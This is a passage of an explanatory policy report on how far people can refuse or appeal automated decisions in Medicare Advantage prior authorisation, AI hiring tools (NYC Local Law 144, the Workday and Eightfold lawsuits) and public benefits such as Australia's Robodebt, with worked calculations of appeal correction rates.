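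AI systems did not make all of these decisions, and the published data do not identify the ones they influenced. In a 2025 survey of 93 insurers, 84% said they used AI or machine learning. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that 68% of those selling individual major medical cover were using or exploring it for approving prior-authorisation requests. That figure includes insurers that were only exploring it. The *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) from NAIC, the regulators' association that ran the survey, puts prior authorisation at 29% "in production", the lowest of ten areas. The survey covered other kinds of health insurance, so it offers only indirect evidence about Medicare Advantage.

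Medicare Advantage plans use AI in prior authorisation, and patient groups allege that AI tools alone have made some of the decisions, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that a committee at UnitedHealthcare, the largest insurer in the programme, approved an "auto authorization model" after learning that it sped up reviews and increased denials. The appeal figures are useful for studying AI decisions because a patient must take the same steps to correct a denial whether software or a clerk produced it.

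Medicare is also an example of an opt-out, since people can choose traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorisation for few services. According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers issued about 12 denials per 100 members in 2024, while traditional Medicare issued about 0.5 per 100. Traditional Medicare denied a larger share of the requests it received, 22.9% compared with 7.7% for Medicare Advantage, so comparing only the share of requests denied would make traditional Medicare look worse. A full comparison would also count what people give up by switching, such as extra benefits.

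In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, launched WISeR, a pilot that tests AI-assisted prior authorisation for selected services within traditional Medicare in six states. Patients in those states who chose traditional Medicare to avoid such systems may now encounter one anyway.

### Why appeals do not reveal the error rate

The figure of 9.3% is a share of all denials, right and wrong. To find the share of *wrong* denials that appeals corrected, one must also know how many of the unchallenged denials were wrong. Suppose for now that a denial is wrong if an appeal would overturn it. Let *t* be the take-up rate for appeals (0.115), *o* the overturn rate (0.807), and *u* the share of unappealed denials that an appeal would have overturned. The corrected share is

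*c* = *to* / [*to* + (1 − *t*)*u*]

Nobody publishes *u*, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Unappealed denials that an appeal would have overturned (*u*) | Wrong denials in total | Share corrected | Wrong denials left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.7% | 3.3 million | 11.5% | 2.9 million |
| 20% | 1.1 million | 34% | 730,000 |
| 5% | 560,000 | 68% | 180,000 |

The value of 80.7% is based on the assumption that people who appeal have no stronger cases than people who do not. The value of 5% is based on the assumption that patients and doctors are good at recognising which denials would be overturned on appeal. All three values fit the published appeal and overturn rates equally well, so the same statistics could come from a process that corrects most mistakes or from one that misses nearly nine in ten of them.

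Comparing insurers doesn't settle whether people appeal their strongest cases first. If they did, insurers with few appeals should overturn a large share of the denials appealed. But KFF found that in 2024 Kaiser had the lowest appeal rate, 1.6%, and the lowest overturn rate, 51%. Kaiser is unusual because it runs its own hospitals, which may change what doctors request and how they settle disagreements.

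Comparing services gives a different picture. The figures in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) come from federal auditors and concern care after a hospital stay:

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
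| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The overturn rate in the table falls as more people appeal, as expected if people with the strongest cases appeal first. But the pattern could have other causes, because the services differ in cost, in the patients they treat and in how often insurers refuse them. An overturn rate of 95% need not mean that appeals reverse many more denials than a rate of 36% does, as the last column (the product of the two before it) shows.

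A denial that is overturned on appeal can still have been correct when the insurer made it. *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018), a report by the US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, gives the example of an insurer that covers outside specialists only on referral. The insurer may correctly refuse a request that arrives without the referral, then approve it on appeal when the doctor sends the missing document. The patient has waited for necessary care whether or not the denial was an error, but a better decision system would have prevented this refusal only if it had also asked for the document.

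Insurers may also reverse their denials for tactical reasons. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the plan's published quality rating. KFF points out that an insurer expecting few appeals may prefer to concede the ones it receives. Its overturn rate would then be high regardless of the quality of its first decisions.

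An insurer can also uphold a wrong denial. Between 2014 and 2016, independent reviewers at the various levels of appeal overturned between 10% and 27% of the denials that reached them, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. Many of these disputes were over payment for care that patients had already received.

### An audit that included unappealed denials

Estimating how many wrong denials are corrected on appeal requires checking a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) reports such a check. The office's staff sampled 250 prior-authorisation denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, of which 247 were eligible. Coding experts compared each file with Medicare's coverage rules. If a case depended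 on medical need, a doctor also reviewed the records, and the auditors counted the care as necessary only if a panel of three doctors agreed.

The auditors estimated that 13.3% of the denials, or 1,631 in that week, had refused care that met Medicare's rules. Within three months, insurers had reversed 343 of these (21%), and the other 1,288 still stood. Every wrong denial in the sample that someone had appealed ended in approval, so *v* was close to 1 and almost all the uncorrected denials were ones that no one had appealed. Appeals alone corrected slightly less than 21%, because insurers found a few of the errors themselves.

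According to KFF, people appealed 7.5% of all denials in 2019. If people with wrong denials had been no more likely to appeal than anyone else, appeals could have corrected at most 7.5% of the errors. The audited figure is higher, which suggests that patients and doctors can sometimes tell which denials are worth appealing, though they still missed most of them.

Treating every overturned denial as a corrected error can be misleading. Insurers overturned more than 80% of appeals in 2019, so appeals reversed at least 6% of all denials. Dividing 6% by the audited error rate of 13.3% would suggest that appeals corrected about 45% of wrong denials, more than twice the share the auditors found. Part of the gap probably comes from denials that were defensible on the original file but were reversed after the insurer received new evidence. Some may also come from appeals that took longer than three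 months and from differences between the 15 insurers and the whole market.

These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is 8.9% to 19.3% for the share of denials that were wrong, and 1.4% to 5.7% for the share that were wrong and reversed. The second estimate, 2.8%, is based on about seven of the 247 denials sampled. It is fairly certain that most wrong denials stood, but the true share of wrong denials that were reversed could easily be 10% or 35%.

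People can also dispute which denials were wrong. Many of the denials relied on clinical criteria that were the insurer's own and not in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan. The auditors could not tell whether CMS would have allowed some of these criteria, because its guidance was too vague. A later rule prohibits Medicare Advantage plans from being more restrictive than traditional Medicare, for coverage from 2024. The appeal rate has risen since 2019, so the corrected share for 2024 may be higher than 21%.

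### Why the 2025 overturn rate looks lower

A new federal rule required insurers to post their results online, starting with those for 2025. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (August 2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials that year, compared with 80.7% in the 2024 data. The two figures measure different things, so the lower one does not show that appeals became less successful.

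The 2024 figure covers all reporting insurers and counts every appeal equally. The 2025 figure covers only the six largest insurers, whose reports represent 69% of Medicare Advantage members, and leaves out urgent requests. Insurers had to post percentages but not the underlying counts, so KFF weighted each result by enrolment.

Weighting insurers by enrolment can change the average overturn rate considerably. Suppose two insurers have a million members each. One receives 10,000 appeals and overturns 90%, and the other receives 1,000 and overturns 40%. The average is 85% if every appeal counts equally, but 65% if the insurers are weighted by enrolment. The real market has a similar imbalance. In 2025 Kaiser overturned 40% of appealed denials and Centene more than 90%, and Kaiser's appeal rate had been extremely low the year before.

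The new data also lack an appeal rate, so nobody can calculate from them what share of denials insurers reversed in 2025. CMS has proposed requiring insurers to report the underlying counts. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI, which would let researchers study those denials separately.

### Harm that a correction cannot undo

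The model uses an average value of *d*, but the harm from waiting varies greatly between people. One patient who waits a week for a walking frame may suffer little, while another may fall during that week and never fully recover, even if an appeal then gets them the frame.

In one case from the 2022 audit, an insurer refused a CT scan for a patient with cancer of the womb, and the doctor needed five weeks to get the refusal reversed. The auditors' medical panel found that the original request had contained enough evidence. In another case, an insurer refused an MRI scan of an injured hand until the patient had an X-ray. The insurer reversed its decision on appeal, but the panel warned that muscles and ligaments might retract during the delay. The HHS Office of Inspector General counted both cases as reversed denials, although neither reversal could undo the delay.

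Even short delays in care after a hospital stay can harm patients. According to KFF, an initial denial delayed care in the three kinds of facility by five to six days on average, and many patients had to pay part of the daily hospital cost while they waited. The inspector general, quoted in Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, links longer waits for rehabilitation after a brain injury to less recovery of function. Extra days in hospital also expose patients to infections and falls.

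Surveys suggest that serious harm is fairly common, though they cannot show how much of it results from wrong denials. Henry reports that 26% of doctors in an American Medical Association (AMA) survey said prior authorisation had led to a serious adverse event for one of their patients, such as hospitalisation, disability or death. The AMA campaigns against current prior-authorisation practices, and the question covers delays before a first decision as well as denials. *Model act on insurer's use of AI* (Carroll, 2025), a set of slides for the AMA, cites a KFF survey of patients whose claims insurers had denied. About a quarter said their health had declined, and a similar share said they could not get the recommended care.

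### When the worst-affected people appeal least

Multiplying average rates also overstates the harm removed if the people who suffer most are the least likely to appeal. Suppose half of all wrong denials cause 10 units of harm each and the other half cause 1 unit each. If 5% of the first group and 35% of the second appeal, and every appeal succeeds immediately, appeals correct 20% of wrong denials but remove only 7.7% of the harm, which is (0.05 × 10 + 0.35 × 1) / (10 + 1).

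In health care, urgent cases can be both the most harmful to deny and the hardest to appeal. Patient advocates told the HHS Office of Inspector General that the appeals process could overwhelm people, particularly the critically ill. A doctor can appeal on the patient's behalf, but according to Carroll, only 20% of doctors say they always do so. Their reasons for not appealing include a lack of resources, a belief that the appeal will fail, and the urgency of the patient's condition.

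A consumer advocate interviewed by the research organisation NORC (2024) said that some patients are better able to fight denials than others. Nursing home residents may be among those less able. In June 2024 insurers refused 40% of their requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11% of requests from other people, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. The difference does not prove that more of the refusals were wrong, since some residents may already receive similar care where they live. But if residents also appeal less often, the overall overturn rate of 95% for appealed denials would be a poor measure of how well appeals protect them.

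Poor notices make unequal take-up worse. When CMS audited 140 Medicare Advantage contracts in 2015, it found that 45% had sent denial letters with missing, incorrect or unclear information. This is a share of contracts, not letters, so it does not mean that *n* was 0.55. The HHS Office of Inspector General also identified 18 contracts that together denied 2.4 million requests in 2016 and received only 1,838 appeals, fewer than one per thousand denials. Most denials in those data concerned payment for care already given, which patients have less reason to contest, but the inspector general thought the low appeal rates might also reflect poor communication.

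### Do expected appeals make first decisions better?

An appeal process could protect people who never use it if the prospect of appeals leads the deployer to make fewer wrong decisions. The model leaves out this benefit because it counts only the wrong decisions that remain. If the prospect of appeals made an insurer more careful, there would be fewer errors to correct, and the process could look less useful even though it was preventing errors. Appeals can also expose a systemic fault whose repair helps everyone.

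How strong this deterrent is depends on what a reversal costs. Suppose an insurer saves *S* by refusing a service and, if an appeal reverses the refusal, must pay for the service plus an extra cost *F* in staff time, penalties or lost reputation. Its expected gain from a wrong denial is

(1 − *c*)*S* − *cF*

If appeals correct 21% of wrong denials, the insurer profits from wrong denials unless *F* is more than 3.8 times *S*. A stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $16,000 on average in 2023, so *F* would have to exceed roughly $60,000. The true threshold is lower, because an insurer that refuses the stay usually has to pay for some cheaper care instead. This calculation describes the financial incentive and is not evidence that insurers deliberately refuse valid requests. Deterrence also depends on how many people appeal. If appeals corrected 80% of wrong denials,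 an *F* of a quarter of *S* would be enough to remove the profit.

Automatic independent review is one way to discourage wrong decisions. Medicare Advantage has it, while Medicaid managed care and the Affordable Care Act marketplaces do not. In 2025, insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplaces. KFF reports that the inspector general suggested the prospect of outside review may lead Medicare Advantage insurers to reconsider their denials more carefully. If so, outside review helps patients who appeal, but it does not necessarily improve the first decision, which is the only one that most patients receive.

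In the WISeR pilot, private vendors can earn a payment for refusing a request that fails Medicare's rules, but not if a resubmission or appeal overturns the refusal, according to CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*. A vendor that wrongly refuses a request loses its fee if someone successfully challenges the refusal and may keep it if nobody does. Losing the fee is a weaker deterrent than a penalty because it leaves the vendor no worse off than if it had never earned the fee.

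WISeR also makes appeals difficult. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that after an unfavourable prior-authorisation decision, an appeal is available only once the provider has performed the service and submitted a claim. The provider can resubmit the request first, but if that fails, it must risk doing the work unpaid in order to appeal. If it declines that risk, the patient cannot appeal either.

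Other controls on the vendors appear modest. According to records obtained by the digital-rights group EFF, low quality scores reduce a vendor's payments by only 5–10%. Two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. CMS required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan, so the agency did not rely on appeals alone. It is unclear from these counts how many refusals were wrong, because the pilot targets services that CMS considers prone to waste and fraud.

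Some members of Congress want to penalise Medicare Advantage insurers whose denials are overturned on appeal too often. The penalty would raise *F*, but an insurer could also avoid it by upholding more of its denials on appeal, especially if few patients appealed further. Automatic independent review would limit that tactic, provided the penalty also counted denials overturned by the outside reviewer.

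The HHS Office of Inspector General warned that frequent denials may discourage doctors from ordering necessary services, because they want to avoid the appeals process. If a doctor never submits a request, the patient has no denial to appeal, so this harm doesn't appear in appeal statistics or an audit of denials.

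## Can job applicants refuse or appeal automated screening?

Job applicants in the United States can seldom refuse automated screening except by not applying, and most can contest a rejection only by suing. New York City requires employers to tell applicants how to request a different process, but employers may refuse. When one recruitment firm let applicants choose between a human and an AI interviewer, most chose the AI. Later modelling suggests that offering this choice can hurt weaker applicants if employers draw conclusions from which interviewer they chose.

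### New York City's right to ask

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, made New York City the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for a job in the city must have an independent auditor test it every year and publish a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool. The notice describes the characteristics the tool assesses and explains how to request another selection process or an accommodation.

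New York City's AI hiring law lets applicants ask for an alternative to automated screening, but an employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for example for a disabled applicant (Wright and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) calls this a right to "opt out", which overstates it. California's new privacy rules will leave many applicants in a similar position, because they exempt much hiring software from their opt-out requirement.

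The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8, exactly the four-fifths threshold that US regulators use. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing the figure, although it may still be breaking federal discrimination law. The audit does not cover age or disability.

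The city was relying on applicants to act on what employers published. It expected informed job seekers to avoid biased tools, and employers to switch to fairer ones to keep attracting candidates. That plan depends on applicants finding the information, understanding it and having somewhere better to apply.

### What 155 job seekers could find

Wright and colleagues tested the first of these conditions in October and November 2023. They trained 155 students at Cornell University to search as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. Across 391 employers, the students found 18 that had published audit reports and 13 that had posted notices, including 11 that had done both. Among the 267 employers with vacancies in the city at the time, 14 had published a report and 12 had posted a notice.

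The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for a report. Employers had put the documents in page footers, drop-down menus and FAQs, often beside similar-looking privacy notices and diversity statements. Students took some statements for notices even though they said the company did *not* use such tools.

A missing notice does not prove that an employer broke the law. The law allows employers to notify candidates by email, and the students could not see those emails because they never submitted applications. An employer might also not use an automated screening tool, or might still be looking for an auditor. Less innocent explanations are possible too, such as an employer completing an audit and keeping it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether there was anything to publish.

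Much of the uncertainty comes from how the law defines a covered tool. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, two employers might buy the same software to help decide which applicants to advance. One weights the software's score at 40%, experience at 30%, and a written test at 30%. The other weights the score at 30%, experience at 30%, and the test at 40%. Only the first employer has to notify applicants, and applicants have no way to check the weights.

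When Consumer Reports wrote to employers on the researchers' behalf, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audit reports that the students had missed. The sample leaned towards employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so disclosure may differ in warehouses and shops.

Of 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold a poor ratio, because it could become evidence in a discrimination case much more expensive than the city's fines. Those fines reach at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

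Even applicants who found a report would have struggled to use it, because none of the reports contained enough explanation to help them decide whether to apply. The reports also did not have to include figures for human reviewers, so applicants could not compare automated screening with human review to judge whether opting out would help them.

The law may have protected some people without their having to do anything. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City to comply. Whether its applicants faced less discrimination afterwards depends on how its recruiters chose among them.

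### What the state's auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 and at first relied mainly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged this enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same material.

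When auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, staff misrouted 75% of them, so people who wanted to complain could easily fail to reach the department. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations by employers that did not disclose their use of AI. Applicants have the same difficulty, so enforcement that relies on their complaints will miss the employers that disclose the least.

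The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to route complaints properly and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that the department began proactive investigations in January 2026 and has since issued its first substantial fines, but names no company or amount. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Better enforcement would help more applicants learn that software is screening them, but it would not give them an alternative to the screening.

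### Seventy thousand applicants and a choice of interviewer

*Voice AI in Firms* (2025), by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, reports a large field experiment that shows what applicants do when they can avoid an AI interview. The researchers worked with the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions on about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned each applicant to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, a human recruiter then used the interview and a standardised test to decide whether to make an offer.

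Of the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI. In the groups without a choice, about 9.7% of those assigned to the AI received an offer, compared with 8.7% of those assigned to a human, an increase of about 12%. The extra offers do not seem to have gone to unsuitable people, since the number who started work and stayed at least 30 days rose by 17%. Recruiters had told the researchers beforehand that they expected the AI interviews to do worse.

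If 1,000 typical applicants had moved from the AI to a human, they would have received about 10 fewer offers, so the human alternative was slightly less favourable on average. But the people who chose a human were not typical. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI, and some of those who avoided it may have had reasons that are lost in an average, such as a speech impairment that the voice agent handled badly.

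About 5% of applicants whom the firm assigned to an AI interviewer ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. When applicants could choose, 22% chose a human. Because the groups were randomly assigned, many people in the AI-only group would presumably have preferred a human too, but they continued the interview. An employer that counted only the applicants who quit would therefore underestimate the demand for an alternative.

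The experiment covers one recruitment firm and one kind of job. Customer-service work consists largely of talking to strangers by phone, so a spoken interview with a machine may suit these applicants better than it would suit a nurse or a senior manager. The AI also differed from most screening software in that it asked the questions and a human judged the answers. The tools at issue in New York and in the lawsuits against hiring vendors score or rank people, sometimes before any recruiter has looked at them, and applicants might feel very differently about being screened that way.

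### What the choice tells an employer

An applicant's choice of interviewer can also affect how the employer judges them. Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi examine this in *Choice as Signal*, which uses data from the PSG experiment to build a model of how applicants and employers behave. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises the results for three scenarios:

| What the employer does with the choice | Employer | Stronger applicants | Weaker applicants |
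|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Loses | More are hired | More are hired |
| Uses it without applicants knowing | Gains considerably | Gain | Lose |
| Uses it, and applicants know | Gains slightly | Gain slightly | Lose, compared with random assignment |

If the employer ignores which interview format applicants chose, applicants benefit by picking the one in which they expect to look better. Their interviews then slightly overstate their ability, and the employer hires more people, including some poor matches.

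An employer can correct for this by taking each applicant's choice into account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of 1,000 applicants are strong and half are weak, and that 70% of the strong ones and 86% of the weak ones choose the AI. The AI group then has 350 strong and 430 weak applicants (45% strong), while the human group has 150 strong and 70 weak applicants (68% strong). The employer therefore has reason, even before the interview, to expect more of an applicant who chose a human.

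Under random assignment, the employer's starting estimate would have been 50% for everyone. Now it averages about 52% for strong applicants and 48% for weak ones. This small shift matters to people close to the cutoff. It also harms the 350 strong applicants who chose the AI, because they start from 45% like everyone else in that group.

Once applicants know that employers draw conclusions from their choice of interviewer, weak applicants have a reason to copy strong ones. This makes the choice less informative, so employers and strong applicants gain less. The choice still tells employers something, because copying hurts applicants who expect to do badly in front of a human. In the model, weaker applicants still do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

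These are calculations from a model, and the experiment did not put applicants through the three scenarios. It is also unclear how often employers use such choices in hiring decisions. Where they do, a ban on retaliation may offer little protection, because a recruiter may mark down everyone who asked for a human without wishing to punish them, believing only that the request predicts a worse candidate.

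An employer could hide an applicant's choice of screening method from whoever makes the hiring decision, for example by giving them a standardised transcript. Chicago Booth suggests limiting the use of personal data or assigning the screening method arbitrarily. Random assignment prevents the choice from signalling anything about the applicant, but it also removes the applicant's ability to refuse. The same is true of the arrangement that performed best overall in the researchers' simulations, which combines human and AI screening. Protecting weak applicants as a group may therefore conflict with letting each person decide.

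New York's law entitles applicants to an alternative to automated screening mainly as a disability accommodation, and asking for one may reveal the disability. Wright and colleagues cite research on a similar problem, in which employers' diversity statements led minority applicants to disclose information that then triggered bias against them.

### Applying elsewhere when employers share a vendor

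An applicant who cannot refuse one employer's software can apply to another employer. Applying elsewhere helps less under *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. Suppose each employer wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants. If four employers make their mistakes independently, a suitable applicant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being rejected by all four. If all four use the same score with the same cutoff, the chance is 1 in 10. The pymetrics records described earlier fall between these extremes.

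Sharing a screening algorithm may hurt employers too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms hiring from the same pool of candidates and shows that both can end up with worse hires on average when they share an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than either firm's own recruiters. When the firms use separate recruiters, one may notice a good candidate the other overlooks, but a shared ranking leads both to make the same mistake. Each firm may still prefer the algorithm because the firm considers only its own accuracy.

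Monoculture also has some advantages for applicants. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024) models a market with many employers and a fixed number of jobs. In this model, a shared algorithm can change who finds work but not how many people do. An applicant whom the algorithm rates highly receives offers from many employers and can take the best one, so more people get their first choice. Submitting many applications also brings less advantage, which helps people who don't have time to do so. Applicants whom the algorithm underrates are worse off, and applying elsewhere does little to help them.

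Employers that share a vendor may not screen applicants in the same way. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, according to Bot Mutiny, but many of them have not switched on the AI features that applicants are challenging. One of these features, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting. The labels that employers see include "strong", "good", "fair", "low" and "unable to score", according to the May 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The same person can be rated "low" for one job and "strong" for another, so a shared feature does not amount to a blacklist. But if the software failed to read a particular CV layout, an applicant who used that layout could have the same problem with every employer that used the software.

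### The case against Workday

No law gives rejected applicants a simple way to appeal, so *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in February 2023, has become the main test of whether they can challenge a vendor in court. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action. Workday had argued that its tools might affect applicants differently from one employer to the next, but Lin did not accept this as a reason to separate the claims at that stage, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The standard of proof for that provisional decision was low.

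The applicants won another ruling in June 2026, when Judge Lin let most of their newer claims go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants and jobs in other states because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. One state's law might therefore protect people wherever they apply, even if they cannot avoid a vendor by searching for jobs elsewhere.

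Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people by using "proxy indicators" such as employment gaps. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies the allegations and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

The applicants may sue, and the dispute is now over whether they may sue together. They want the court to certify nationwide classes for claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday objected on 10 November 2026 that the classes would "sweep in millions of applicants" at hundreds of employers over six years. Lin will consider the request on 9 March 2027, together with Workday's motion to break up the age collective. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

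Evidence may be the applicants' greatest difficulty. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained in the case contains no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. The applicants may have other evidence, but the missing ages show how hard discrimination can be to prove when nobody has kept the necessary records. A New York bias audit would not have filled this gap, since those audits do not cover age.

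In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a case brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment-discrimination law. The company's software automatically rejected older applicants. One of them discovered this by applying again with a more recent date of birth and receiving an interview. Changing the birth date can expose a fixed age limit, but it would reveal much less about a system that combines many features and does not collect birth dates.

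Applicants may also get less help from the federal government than before. Mills reports that the Justice Department argued in a June 2026 memo that the EEOC's guidelines on *disparate impact* conflict with federal law. Disparate impact is discrimination in a practice's effects, regardless of intent. Claims about hiring algorithms often depend on this doctrine because an applicant can rarely show that anyone meant to discriminate. Attorneys general from 14 states replied in September that the doctrine remains valid and that they can enforce it under state law.

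Few lawsuits have challenged automated screening, even though surveys suggest that more than 80% of US employers use AI somewhere in hiring. Experts quoted in Claims Journal think this may be because the cases are complicated and many applicants do not know that software screened them. The small number of lawsuits is therefore poor evidence that the tools work well.

### Treating a score as a consumer report

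In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, a vendor whose customers include Microsoft and Morgan Stanley, seeking something closer to an ordinary right of appeal for applicants. They argue that Eightfold's assessments of applicants are "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the federal law that lets people see and dispute the files that credit bureaus and background-check companies hold on them. They do not allege discrimination. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* suggests that no earlier case had applied this theory to an AI hiring tool.

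The plaintiffs in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* allege that the company combines what applicants submit with outside information, such as social media profiles and location data, and scores each person from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". They say employers typically look only at people with high scores, so recruiters may discard the rest unread. Applicants cannot see or correct the outside data. Eightfold denies that it scrapes social media.

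Under the 1970 act, a consumer report includes information about someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics that a *consumer reporting agency* supplies to help decide whether that person is eligible for credit, insurance or a job. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to provide these reports to others. The plaintiffs argue that a score sold to employers is a consumer report whether a clerk or a language model produced it.

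They can cite guidance that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued in 2024 but withdrew in May 2025. The bureau thought a developer could qualify as an agency if its scores used data from sources other than the employer receiving them, including the developer's other customers. Because that guidance is no longer in force, the court will have to interpret the act without it.

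Eightfold rejects the comparison with a credit bureau. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it told the court in April that it makes software that employers build into their own systems, and that the act does not cover analyzing information applicants provide for an employer's internal use. Much may therefore depend on where the data came from. Eightfold would look more like a supplier of office software if it evaluated only what applicants sent to each employer, and more like a background-check company if it added facts from elsewhere.

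The case is now in federal court in California, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Mills still described the legal question as open in October 2026.

If the applicants won, the ruling would affect when people can appeal as well as whether they can. An employer that plans to reject someone because of a consumer report must first notify them and give them a copy, as the plaintiffs emphasise in *Lawsuit Claims Eightfold AI Unlawfully Collects Job Applicants’ Data*. Applicants would then learn about the score while the job might still be open. The duty would apply to every such rejection, so it would not depend on applicants searching a website for half an hour.

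The right to dispute a report, like Colorado's right to correct data, works best against factual errors. It would do less for someone with an accurate profile and a low score. Correcting the vendor's file might also help an applicant with other employers that used it. But under the act, the employer could still reject the applicant after the correction, and the applicant would not be entitled to have a person assess the application instead.

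## Can people who depend on public benefits refuse or challenge an automated decision?

People who depend on public benefits can rarely refuse an automated decision, because only the state offers the payment. They usually have a right to appeal, but in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, faulty systems ran for years despite individual appeals. In Arkansas, a formula cut disabled people's home care until legal aid lawyers found out how it worked and won a court order that stopped its use for everyone.

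### Leaving means losing the payment

Someone who claims unemployment benefit cannot turn to another government the way a rejected job applicant can try another employer. Claimants who refuse to answer the agency's questions or follow its process usually lose the payment, which few can afford. In 2025, Australia's unemployment payment was between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight for most recipients, below the A$978 that researchers estimated as the poverty line for a single adult.

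A claimant who gives up saves the agency money, so leaving puts no financial pressure on it to improve.

People may be subject to automated decisions even after they stop claiming benefits. Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover alleged overpayments, also pursued former recipients. According to barnoldlaw (2023), they had to agree to repay, and those who did not respond could face debt collectors and lose their tax refunds.

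### Robodebt: people won, but the rule stayed

Robodebt compared the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with tax office records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax data were annual. The scheme used the annual figures to calculate fortnightly earnings and issued debt notices automatically (The New Daily, 2023). The simplest form of the calculation divided a year's income by 26.

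Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Their annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate A$1,000 of unreported income for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. They might need payslips several years old to disprove this.

Before Robodebt, the agency compared these records only to choose about 20,000 files a year for an officer to examine. Robodebt treated a discrepancy between the records as evidence of a debt rather than a reason to investigate. *Accountability and justice*, the 2022 final report of an Australian Senate committee's inquiry into the scheme, put the illegitimate debts at A$1.73 billion, charged to about 433,000 people.

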